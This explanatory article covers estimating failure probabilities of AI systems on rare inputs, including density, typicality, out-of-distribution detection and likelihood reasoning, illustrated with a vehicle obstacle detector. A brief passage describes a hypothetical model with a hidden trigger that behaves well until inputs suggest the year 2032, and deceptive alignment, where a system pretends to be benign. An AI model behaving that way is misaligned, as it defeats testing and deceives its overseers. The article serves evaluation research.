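# Evaluating AI systems on rare inputs in continuous input spaces

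## Inputs, failures and failure probability

Testers evaluate an AI system by giving it inputs and comparing its outputs with some standard of correct behaviour. If there are few possible inputs, as with a lift that has a dozen buttons, they can try them all. But camera images, radar returns and temperature readings vary continuously, so nearly every input that a system handles in use is one that no tester has tried. Testers therefore have to reason from a small set of tried inputs to an enormous set of untried ones. This is hardest when failures are rare, because a test programme of ordinary size may not contain any. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) treated the problem for neural networks as one of estimating a small probability, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024)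 took the same approach to language models.

### An obstacle detector

For example, a delivery vehicle might have a forward-facing camera that produces colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network classifies each image as "obstacle" or "clear", and the vehicle brakes when the output is "obstacle".

The *input space* is the set of all images the detector can receive. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, so an image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If the brightnesses are real numbers, every image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the input space is continuous.

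The *input distribution*, written D, is the probability distribution that the images are assumed to come from. For a vehicle in Phoenix in July, D puts nearly all its probability on bright, dry roads, while in Tromsø in January it puts much of it on snow and darkness. Nobody knows the true D of a working vehicle exactly. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that testers build a model of it from expert knowledge or data. According to the Stanford AI Lab, such a model can include variation in sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather.

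A *specification* defines what counts as correct. The detector, for example, might be required to output "obstacle" whenever an object taller than 30 centimetres stands in the vehicle's lane within 40 metres. Corso and colleagues give an aviation example in which two aircraft must never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Both are safety properties, meaning that they rule out some bad event, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a system violates them.

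A *failure* is an output that violates the specification, and the *failure region*, F, is the set of inputs on which the system fails. F can be one connected patch or thousands of scattered pockets.

An image may not determine whether an object was in the lane, because two different roads could in principle produce the same image. The usual remedy is to let the input x stand for the whole scene, including the image, but for simplicity we assume here that the image is enough. Whether an error causes harm can also depend on the frames around it. A single wrong frame out of thirty in a second may do no harm, while ten in a row may cause a crash. If the specification concerns sequences of frames, then x is a sequence too, and one second of video comes to about 4.5 million numbers. The definitions stay the same, but testers have to search a far larger space.

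### Failure probability

The *failure probability* is the probability, under a named input distribution, that an input falls in the failure region:

p = P(x ∈ F), for x drawn from D.

When D has a density f (a probability per unit of volume at each point), p is the integral of f over F. Webb and colleagues write it this way, using a function s(x) that is zero or greater exactly when the network violates the property being checked. One of their examples is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft by choosing among five steering decisions, given the positions, orientations and speeds of both. Engineering textbooks use the same integral for other kinds of system. LibreTexts' *Calculating a Failure Probability* treats each trial as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "failure" with probability p, so estimating p means estimating the coin's bias.

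Suppose the detector's failure probability is p = 10⁻⁶ per frame. At thirty frames a second, it fails on average about once every nine hours of driving. The failures tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike.

The failure probability p depends on both the system and the input distribution, so it means very little when quoted without the distribution. If the detector fails mostly on snow, p may be negligible in Phoenix and alarming in Tromsø, even though the network is the same. Parulekar and Liu (2026) make this point in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* when they call the rarity of a failure relative. Wu and Hilton care about very small probabilities because a shift in the distribution, especially one chosen by an attacker, can make rare inputs common.

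Webb and colleagues argue that F is almost certainly not empty for a network that recognises objects in a vehicle's path, and that proving it empty would probably be intractable even if a perfect network existed. A manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy, and an estimate of how often the network fails is far more useful for that decision than knowing that it can fail. However, p does not account for how serious a failure is. A needless stop for a plastic bag and a failure to detect a child count equally if both breach the specification. The number of failures also depends on how many inputs the system handles. At p = 10⁻⁶, a system that handles a billion inputs a day fails about a thousand times a day.

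### Probability zero and vanishing probability

Under a continuous distribution, an outcome with probability zero can still occur. Suppose the distance to the nearest object is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 metres. The probability that it is within one metre of 37 metres is 0.02. The probability falls to 0.0002 for within one centimetre, 2 × 10⁻⁸ for within one micrometre, and zero for exactly 37 metres. The same is true of every other exact distance, yet the object must be at one of them.

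Images behave the same way. A small box with sides of length ε around an image x has a probability of roughly f(x) times ε to the power 150,528, where f is the density. This probability is extremely small but positive whenever f(x) and ε are positive, and it falls to zero as the box shrinks to a point.

One isolated failing image would therefore add nothing to p. Webb and colleagues equate a value of exactly zero with classical verification of a network, which is a slight simplification, since a formal proof would also have to exclude isolated points. The difference seldom matters for ordinary neural networks, because their scores change continuously with the input. If the score for "clear" is higher than the score for "obstacle" by some margin on an image of a pedestrian, it is also higher on every image close enough to that one. A clear-cut failure is therefore surrounded by a region of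 other failures, and this region has positive probability as long as D gives it positive density. Testers will never see the exact failing image again, but they may see another image from the same region.

Real cameras are digital, so the continuous picture is an idealisation. An 8-bit camera records each brightness as one of 256 levels, which gives 256 to the power 150,528, or about 10^362,500, possible images. Because this set is finite, an individual image can have a probability above zero. If all images were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^−362,500. They are not equally likely. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and a covered lens may well return the same black frame twice. But a million vehicles filming around the clock for ten years would record only about 10^16 frames, and sensor noise alone makes an exact repeat of an ordinary street scene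 very unlikely. Testers could in principle check every possible image, but most individual images have probabilities so small that in practice testers face the same problem as in the continuous case, where those probabilities are zero.

Any particular long text prompt also has a tiny probability, even though text is discrete. A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Wu and Hilton studied small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and drew each token of a prompt independently, so the probability of a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For thirty tokens drawn uniformly from the full vocabulary, that product is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Natural language is much more predictable, but if each token had on average one chance in ten given the tokens before it, a prompt of a thousand tokens would still have a probability of about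 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A one-word greeting arrives many times a day, but a long document with a question at the end will almost certainly never arrive again in the same form.

Events made up of such prompts can still have probabilities large enough to measure. Wu and Hilton studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and established the true values by running about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model for each distribution. Each of those probabilities is the sum of the probabilities of many prompts, each much rarer than the output itself.

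Text, unlike an image, cannot be changed by arbitrarily small steps. Inserting a single "not" can reverse what a prompt asks for, so a failing prompt is not guaranteed to have failing neighbours. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by working with the model's activations, the lists of real numbers it computes internally, which form a continuous space.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Writers on this subject call both inputs and outputs "rare", and the two call for different tests. An input is rare if inputs of its kind seldom occur. An output is rare for a fixed input if the system chooses its outputs partly at random and seldom produces that one. Language models usually choose outputs this way, computing a probability for each possible next token and then drawing one according to those probabilities. The obstacle detector, by contrast, always gives the same answer for the same image.

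Papers' titles don't reliably show whether the rarity comes from the inputs or from sampling the outputs. Wu and Hilton write about rare outputs, but they always take the model's highest-scoring token, which makes the model deterministic, so all the rarity in their experiments comes from the inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate the two sources. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question, and a behaviour frequency as the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. They found that many queries have elicitation probabilities that are small but above zero, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model refuses nearly every time.

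The distinction matters for testing because running the same prompt repeatedly can reveal rare outputs but does not help find rare inputs. In a made-up example, model A fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run, whatever the prompt. Both have an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁶. If a tester picks 1,000 prompts at random and runs each 1,000 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63% for model B and about 0.1% for model A. If the tester instead runs a million different prompts once each, the chance is about 63% for both.

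In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) points out that a randomised model can be treated as deterministic by adding random bits to its input. F then becomes a set of pairs, each made up of a prompt and a string of bits, and the formula for p stays the same. This works for calculating p, but for an audit it still matters that users can repeat a prompt as often as they like and normally can't control the bits.

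### Failure and deviant behaviour

Suppose the detector reports "clear" when a grey pallet is lying on wet asphalt at dusk. It has learned to detect objects largely by their contrast with the background, and this pallet has hardly any. This is an ordinary error, in which a rule that works on ten thousand other images gives the wrong answer on this one.

Another kind of failure is *deviant behaviour*, in which the system follows a different rule or aim from the one it shows on ordinary inputs. Hilton describes a hypothetical model that checks every input for signs of the current year, such as the dates on newspaper articles. It does what its developers want as long as the year seems to be earlier than 2032, and does something completely different once the signs point to 2032. The most worrying version of deviant behaviour is what the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural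 Networks* calls deceptive alignment, in which a malign system pretends to be benign, but deviant behaviour does not require any intention to deceive.

Both kinds count equally towards p. A single wrong output is not enough to identify its kind, because the two kinds differ in how the system arrives at its outputs across many inputs.

### How often, where and why

An auditor judging the detector wants to know how often it fails, where in the input space it fails, and why. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, two detectors can have the same failure probability of 10⁻⁶ while one misses only people in dark clothes at night and the other misses all kinds of objects, with no visible pattern. Engineers could retrain the first detector on night scenes or keep the vehicle indoors after sunset, but they have no such remedy for the second.

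Corso and colleagues divide the technical work into three tasks, which cover the first two questions. Falsification searches for any input that makes the system fail, most-likely failure analysis searches for the failing input with the highest likelihood under D, and failure probability estimation computes p. Falsification alone reveals little about where the system fails. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) concentrates on estimating p because doing so also finds failures and makes it possible to identify the most likely one.

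How hard F is to find also depends on its location. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, reports two case studies. In the first, a car following another had to brake in time, and the failures were in a small region near the edge of the conditions that a simplified model had marked as safe. In the second, a drone had to stay within a band of heights. The input space had more dimensions and the failures were sparse, so a search that relied on an initial guess about their location risked looking in the wrong place.

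This literature has paid less attention to why systems fail, and p helps little with that question because it is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers explainability late, after falsification and probability estimation. In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) made interpretable results one of his aims and tested his methods on a rule-based driving policy at a pedestrian crossing and at a T-junction. Hilton hopes to find explanations by examining the network itself. In the 2032 example, an analyst who could read the model's internal workings might see the branch that checks the year without having to produce an input that triggers it.

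## Probability zero, low density and atypicality

An auditor who wants to test the obstacle detector on rare inputs has to define "rare". A rare input could be one with probability zero, one where the input distribution has low density, one outside the distribution's typical set, or one in a low-probability class the auditor named in advance. Only the last definition works, because it makes the auditor state choices that the density and typicality definitions leave implicit.

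### Probability zero

Under a continuous distribution, every individual input has probability zero, so defining "rare" as "has probability zero" would not distinguish rare inputs from common ones. By that definition, a frame of an empty road at noon would be as rare as a frame of a horse standing on a motorway.

Individual digital images and texts have tiny rather than zero probabilities, but a tiny probability is still a poor guide to whether an input is atypical. A long prompt that will never be sent again may be a routine request to summarise a letter.

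In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) discuss the same difficulty in out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. They point out that every new input differs from all the earlier ones, but people care about only some of the differences.

### Low density

Density does vary from input to input, so it looks like a better candidate. The trouble is that its value depends on the coordinates.

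Suppose a warehouse camera measures cubic parcels, and the edge length x of a parcel, in metres, has density 2x between 0 and 1. A parcel with an edge of 0.9 metres then has a density of 1.8, and one with an edge of 0.1 metres has a density of 0.2. By this measure the small parcel is nine times rarer than the large one. A second engineer records the same parcels by volume, z = x³. To find the density of z, she needs the change-of-variables formula. For a smooth invertible relabelling z = f(x), it is

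p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′(x), because it measures how much f stretches a small volume around x.

For the parcels, f′(x) = 3x², so the new density is 2x / (3x²) = 2/(3x). The density is now 0.74 for the large parcel and 6.67 for the small one. This reverses the earlier order and makes the large parcel look nine times rarer, although the parcels themselves have not changed. Changing units from metres to centimetres would divide every density by 100 and keep the order. A relabelling can reorder the inputs only if it stretches some regions more than others.

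Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this observation into the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detection method should give the same verdict under any continuous invertible change in how the inputs are represented. They argue by analogy with an ideal classifier, which labels a photograph of a cat "cat" whether it reads raw pixels, a JPEG file or an encrypted copy, because the label belongs to the photographed object and an invertible change of format loses no information about it. Whether an object is anomalous should likewise depend on the object, not its format.

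A method that flags low-density inputs violates the principle, and Le Lan and Dinh show that the violation can be arbitrarily bad. Under weak conditions, every distribution has an invertible relabelling that makes it uniform. For the parcels, z = x² does this, because the density of z is 2x / 2x = 1. Every parcel then has the same density, so density cannot identify any parcel as rare.

Their next result lets someone choose the ranking freely. Take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. There is a relabelling under which the density at each input equals s(x). In one dimension it is

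f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt.

The slope of this function is p/s, so dividing p by the slope gives s. The change from edge length to volume is the special case s(x) = 2/(3x), for which the integral is x³. When there are many dimensions, changing one of them is enough. A manufacturer could therefore make an awkward class of inputs look ordinary by choosing coordinates that give it a high density, without changing the data or the model.

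Le Lan and Dinh prove that fixing the distribution, for example by requiring coordinates in which the inputs follow a standard Gaussian, doesn't prevent this in two or more dimensions. For any two points, they construct a relabelling that swaps the two densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. It rotates the region containing the two points by half a turn around their midpoint, and the angle of rotation decreases to zero further out.

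### Natural coordinates

One might object that people don't store images in coordinates designed to mislead. Pixels and metres are the natural way to describe images and lengths, so, on this view, density in those coordinates is what matters.

A precise version of this defence, in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025), starts from the standard statistical result that the best way to separate two sources is to rank inputs by the ratio of their densities. If the outliers are uniformly distributed over the input space, their density is constant, so the ratio depends only on the density of the ordinary data, and ranking by low density is the best possible method. But a distribution that is uniform over edge lengths is not uniform over volumes, so the defence holds only in coordinates where the outliers are uniform,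 and choosing those coordinates amounts to guessing where the outliers lie.

Le Lan and Dinh reply to the objection that a preference for certain coordinates is prior knowledge about what counts as anomalous, and that whoever relies on it should state and defend it. They doubt that default formats should be trusted. A pixel value is produced by a lens, a sensor and processing software, all of which engineers tuned for purposes other than detecting anomalies. For a long time, manufacturers adjusted film and sensors to perform well on the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for calibrating colour.

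They also construct an example in which density in ordinary pixel coordinates is a misleading guide to anomalies. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them in varied dark shades, with about one in a thousand white and about one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a viewer as the anomalies, but they have the same density as the varied dark pixels, which spread over a region of colour space a thousand times larger. A density threshold therefore can't flag the white pixels without flagging the varied dark ones too, though it can flag the dark grey pixels, which a viewer hardly notices.

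One remedy is to use a density ratio, which divides the density of ordinary inputs by that of an explicit background distribution, a guess about where anomalies come from. Relabelling multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. If the background for the parcels is uniform over edge length, the ratio is 1.8 for the large parcel and 0.2 for the small one, whether the engineers measure by edge length or by volume. Someone has to choose the background, though, and a threshold on density alone makes that assumption without stating it.

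### Outside the typical set

In high dimensions, low density also fails as a criterion for rare inputs, even without contrived coordinates. A sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the origin, where all the numbers are zero. But the squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually near 1,000, and the distance is usually near √1000 ≈ 31.6. About 99.7% of samples lie at a distance between 29.4 and 33.7, and the chance that a sample lies within half the usual distance of the origin is below 10⁻¹³⁸.

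For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the probability that a sample falls in a thin shell at distance r from the origin is the density there times the shell's volume. The density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), which falls as r grows, while the volume is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, which grows extremely fast. Their product peaks at about r = 31.6. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at that distance, but there is so little volume near the origin that practically no sample falls there.

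Low density is a poor definition of rarity, because the input with the highest density can look unlike any sample. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but the samples all look like static.

The *typical set* captures where the samples do lie. It contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density:

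|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x), called the entropy, and ε is a tolerance. For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, with ‖x‖ the distance from the origin, and this describes a shell around radius √d. An input is then atypical if its density is unusually low or unusually high. Nalisnick and colleagues built a test on this idea. It compares the average log-density of a batch of inputs, or of a single input, with the average over the training data, and flags the batch if the gap is larger than chance would explain.

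Typicality fixes the problem with the origin, but it still depends on the choice of coordinates because it is a condition on density. Le Lan and Dinh note that in the coordinates that make a distribution uniform, every input has exactly the average log-density, so every input passes the test. The construction that swaps a high-density input with a low-density one can just as easily swap a typical input with an atypical one.

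Whether a sample is typical also depends on how typicality is measured. Li and colleagues ask why anyone should judge a Gaussian sample by its distance from the origin rather than by, say, the average of its 1,000 numbers. That average is nearly always within 0.1 of zero. By this measure the origin is typical and a list of 1,000 ones is atypical, because the average of the list is more than 31 standard deviations from zero. By distance, the origin is atypical and the list of ones is typical, since it lies at exactly √1000. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, by Wang, Dai and colleagues, describes a family of inputs that also pass the distance test. Each input consists of two numbers, whose squares add up to 2, repeated as a pair 500 times. It has the right distance from the origin but looks nothing like random numbers.

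Wang and colleagues add that the Gaussian picture may not apply to real data. Mathematicians have proved that probability concentrates in a typical set for certain well-behaved families of distributions, but natural images may not belong to any of these families. For example, an image collection can include both busy street scenes and plain skies. Their log-densities differ greatly, so the average log-density of the collection does not describe either kind of image.

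### Likelihood-based detectors in practice

Machine-learning researchers have extensively tried using low density and atypicality to detect unusual inputs. They train a generative model to learn the distribution of the training data, then use it to compute the density of each new input, which they call the input's likelihood. The idea of refusing to make a prediction where the likelihood is low goes back at least to the 1990s.

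Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a generative model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model's density was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher for a typical house number than for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other families of generative model showed the same effect. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as one would expect.

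The 2019 typicality test was an attempt to explain and fix this failure. The model never generates images of house numbers, perhaps because they lie in a region of high density but negligible volume, like the region around the origin of the Gaussian. Other researchers attributed the failure to errors in the learned models, or argued that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. Wang and colleagues found the same failure with an ordinary multivariate Gaussian fitted to the images, which suggests that it is not specific to deep networks. Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes a perfect model, so better training alone cannot guarantee that the failure will go away.

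The problem was still there in 2026, when Bomatter, Geary and Gouk published *The Signal in the Noise*. They trained a continuous normalising flow, a more recent kind of generative model that turns random Gaussian noise into images through a reversible process. They compared likelihood and typicality with their own method, which runs an image backwards through the flow and checks whether the resulting numbers look like independent Gaussian draws. The table gives the probability that each method rates a random foreign image as more suspicious than a random image from the familiar dataset, so guessing scores 0.5. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs.

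| Training images | Foreign images | Low likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |

The model still assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to the photographs it learned from. The typicality test corrects most of this error but does worse than guessing on faces, and the images it rated most suspicious were CIFAR-10's own pictures with plain backgrounds. The noise test scores highest in every comparison in the table, but its score of 0.671 on faces is modest. It also relies on the noise coordinates that the flow has learned, which are not unique. Le Lan and Dinh's swapping result applies here because the Gaussian is fixed but the positions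 of individual inputs within it are not.

Other researchers are still trying to make likelihood work. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that an entropy-based correction restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. Järve and colleagues attribute the problem to measuring density in pixel space. They instead measured density on the features that an image classifier computes internally, and report that this matched leading methods on a standard benchmark. This useful result also illustrates how much depends on the choice of coordinates. Likelihood and typicality also remain in practical use. For example, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes both among the methods it compares on recordings of brain activity.

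Li and colleagues doubt that improving the density model is the right goal. In their simplest example, ordinary inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the ordinary inputs ranks a random foreign input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, which places the ordinary inputs far below zero, does so about 92% of the time, because it gives larger numbers higher suspicion scores and foreign inputs tend to be larger. Detecting foreign inputs requires some information about what they are like, which the density of ordinary inputs does not contain.

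### Failure rates given an exact condition

An auditor might ask for the failure rate under an exact condition, such as an object at exactly 37 metres, to avoid defining rare inputs. Ordinary conditional probability leaves this rate undefined because it divides the probability of "failure and condition" by the probability of the condition, and both are zero here. The auditor can instead take a narrow range around the exact condition and let it shrink, but the resulting rate can depend on the shape of the range. This is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

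The classic example is a random point on a globe. Given that the point lies on the equator, every longitude is equally likely. Given that it lies on a particular meridian, latitudes near the equator are more likely than those near the poles if the condition is the limit of a thin wedge between two neighbouring meridians, because the wedge is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. Half of the wedge's area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, but only a third of the meridian's length does. This is surprising because a meridian is an arc of the same kind of circle as the equator, so one would expect every latitude to be equally likely.

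*A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) gives a version of the paradox with two equal numbers, which can be adapted to a vehicle test. Let x₁ be the distance to the car ahead and x₂ the distance to the car behind, each independently uniform between 0 and 100 metres, and suppose that the system fails whenever the car ahead is closer than 10 metres. The failure rate when the two distances are equal depends on how "equal" is defined. If it means that the difference x₁ − x₂ is nearly zero, the shared distance is uniform and the failure rate is 10%. If it means that the ratio x₁/x₂ is nearly one, the permitted gap between the distances grows with the distance itself, so long distances count for more and the failure rate is 1%. The rates still differ by a factor of ten as the tolerance shrinks to zero, even though both definitions approach the same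 set of inputs.

Mathematicians deal with the paradox in several ways. Kolmogorov rejected conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero, according to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), while Borel wanted a realistic description of the measurement, with a partition into events of positive probability. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) argues that the paradox arises only from conditioning on a bare event without naming the variable that took the value, so conditioning on "the difference is zero" and conditioning on "the ratio is one" are both legitimate but answer different questions. In *The lion in the attic*, Bungert and Wacker (2020) propose a canonical choice of conditional distribution, observing that almost any probability distribution could otherwise serve.

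Borel's demand is the easiest for an audit to meet. One rangefinder may be accurate to within 10 centimetres at any distance, and another to within 1% of the reading. If a user of each instrument reports that two distances are "equal", the two reports refer to different sets of situations, both with positive probability. Zero-probability events also cause problems in theories of choice, but an auditor who states a tolerance never has to condition on one.

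### Classes named in advance

The remaining definition is that a rare input belongs to a class, named in advance, that has low probability under a named distribution. Frames that show a person lying in the road could be such a class. To apply this definition, an auditor has to name a distribution and a partition, which divides the input space into classes.

The probability of a class of inputs does not depend on the coordinates used to describe them. If 1% of the cubic parcels in a warehouse have edges shorter than 10 centimetres, then 1% have volumes below 0.001 cubic metres, because these are the same parcels. Evaluators can estimate the probability by counting cases in a random sample, without a density model. If 40 of a million randomly chosen frames show a person lying in the road, the probability of that class is about 4 in 100,000.

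Choosing the partition requires judgement. Le Lan and Dinh point out that there are infinitely many ways to mark off 5% of a distribution as outliers. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the 5% could be the two tails beyond ±1.96 or the strip within 0.063 of the mean. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer either. An auditor who prefers the tails does so because of something she knows about the system or about the harm that errors would cause.

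How finely an evaluator divides the input space matters as much as where she draws the lines. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and the breeds within each species are too, any single dog breed is a hundred times rarer than any single cat breed. An ordinary spaniel then looks like a strange input if she partitions by breed, but not if she partitions by species. Differences between breeds are irrelevant if she wants to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

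This is also why the auditor should name the classes before looking at the input. Afterwards, she could put any frame in a rare class by describing it in enough detail, such as a grey van, a cyclist in a red jacket and three pigeons on the kerb. Each added detail shrinks the class until, in the limit, it contains only one input and has probability zero, as every single input does.

Text needs the same care. Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices about how to divide text into units, or which inputs to treat as the same, can change the probabilities in a similar way, although their relabelling construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs. For example, two prompts that differ only in a spelling mistake are separate inputs to a language model, but an auditor may want to count them as one. "Prompts in Welsh that ask about the dose of a medicine" is a usable class if there is a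 reliable way to decide which prompts belong to it.

Low density and atypicality can still help define a class of inputs, since the inputs outside a model's typical set form a class, usually one with low probability. An auditor who uses this class should state the model, coordinates and tolerance that define it, and explain why it matters whether an input belongs to it. She also has to check how often real inputs fall into the class, because a learned model may be wrong about that.

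A claim that an input is rare must also specify the distribution, since snow on the road is rare in Phoenix and ordinary in Tromsø. "The detector was tested on rare inputs" is therefore incomplete. A complete claim would be "The testers used frames with snow on the road, which make up fewer than one in 100,000 frames on the vehicle's routes in Phoenix." Anyone can check that snow is rare by this definition, but its rarity doesn't establish whether the detector is more likely to fail on those frames.

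## Whether a rare input is evidence of deviant behaviour

An auditor who finds a failure on a strange input may suspect something worse than an ordinary error. If the obstacle detector reports "clear" while a horse stands on the motorway, for example, she might reason like this:

1. This input was very improbable.
2. So something unusual is going on.
3. Systems fail more often on unusual inputs.
4. So the failure reveals a hidden defect or a hidden aim.

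The first statement is informative only if it means that the frame belongs to a rare class named in advance, such as "large animals on the carriageway". Even then, an improbable input does not show that anything unusual is happening, and a hidden aim seldom explains a single failure on a rare input better than an ordinary error does.

### Improbable events and rival hypotheses

Inferring that something unusual is going on because an event was improbable resembles modus tollens, a valid rule of logic. Under that rule, if a theory implies that something will not happen, and it happens, the theory is false. The probabilistic version would be that if a theory implies that something will probably not happen, and it happens, the theory is probably false.

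The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002) that the probabilistic version is invalid. He was responding to the claim that complex organs are too improbable to have evolved, but his examples apply more widely. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal pack is 1 in 52, but drawing it is no reason to think the pack is abnormal. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, every sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If improbability alone counted against a theory, any result would be evidence that the coin was unfair.

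Sober explains that a theory can predict each of many events well and still give a tiny probability to all of them together. The same is true of images. A model of road scenes might assign 99% probability to each of a frame's 150,528 brightness values, given the values before it, and the whole frame would still have a probability of only about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷.

Sober also rejects the weaker rule that an event lowers the probability of any theory that made it improbable, using an example from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone draws a white ball from an urn and wants to know whether it is the one with 2% white balls. Drawing white from that urn is improbable, but if the only other urn has 0.0001% white balls, the draw favours the 2% urn by a factor of 20,000.

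The rule that handles these cases correctly is the *law of likelihood*. An observation E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if and only if

P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂).

Only the comparison matters, so both probabilities can be tiny. Statisticians commonly measure how strongly E favours H₁ by the ratio of the two probabilities. The law does not determine which hypothesis is more probable overall, since that also depends on how plausible each one was beforehand.

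The auditor therefore needs an alternative to the hypothesis that the camera is filming ordinary traffic, such as that someone has connected the detector to a test feed of artificial scenes. Suppose horses appear in one frame in 100 on test feeds and one in ten million on the road. A frame showing a horse then favours the test feed by a factor of 100,000. But if only one vehicle in a million is connected to a test feed, real traffic is still ten times more probable than a test feed after the horse appears. If test feeds show horses no more often than roads do, the horse is not evidence of a test feed.

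Metanexus' *Another Way to Detect Design?*, a reply to Sober, objects that the likelihood approach does not explain how to choose the event whose probabilities are compared. One of its examples is Caputo, a New Jersey official whose own party came first on nearly every ballot he arranged. Under a fair coin, the exact order he produced is as probable as any other. It looks suspicious only if someone chooses to describe it as "his party nearly always first". Caputo's case does not require this grouping, because the exact order is more probable if he favoured his party than if he used a fair coin. The objection is stronger in an audit, because nobody can calculate the probability of an exact camera frame on the hypothesis that a detector has a hidden aim. The auditor therefore has to compare classes of frames defined in advance.

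### Accuracy under distribution shift

Systems do tend to fail more often on unusual inputs. Researchers study this under the heading of *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs a system later receives. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides it into three types. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not, as when a vehicle trained in Phoenix drives in snow. A label shift changes how often each answer is correct, as when obstacles become more common. A concept shift changes which answer is correct for a given input.

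How much accuracy falls depends on the shift and the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports accuracy on ten kinds of altered photograph for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and for a ResNet-50 network trained with DINO, a later method that learns from unlabelled images. The table shows six of the ten.

| Alteration | AlexNet | DINO ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
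| Saturation | 44.3% | 60.1% |
| Brightness | 40.6% | 58.9% |
| Contrast | 8.4% | 52.4% |
| Fog | 13.9% | 47.6% |
| Snow | 12.1% | 40.3% |
| Motion blur | 13.0% | 39.2% |

Changing the contrast is the most damaging of the ten alterations for AlexNet, but it ranks only near the middle for the newer network. An auditor therefore cannot expect every system's failures to follow a single ranking of inputs by strangeness.

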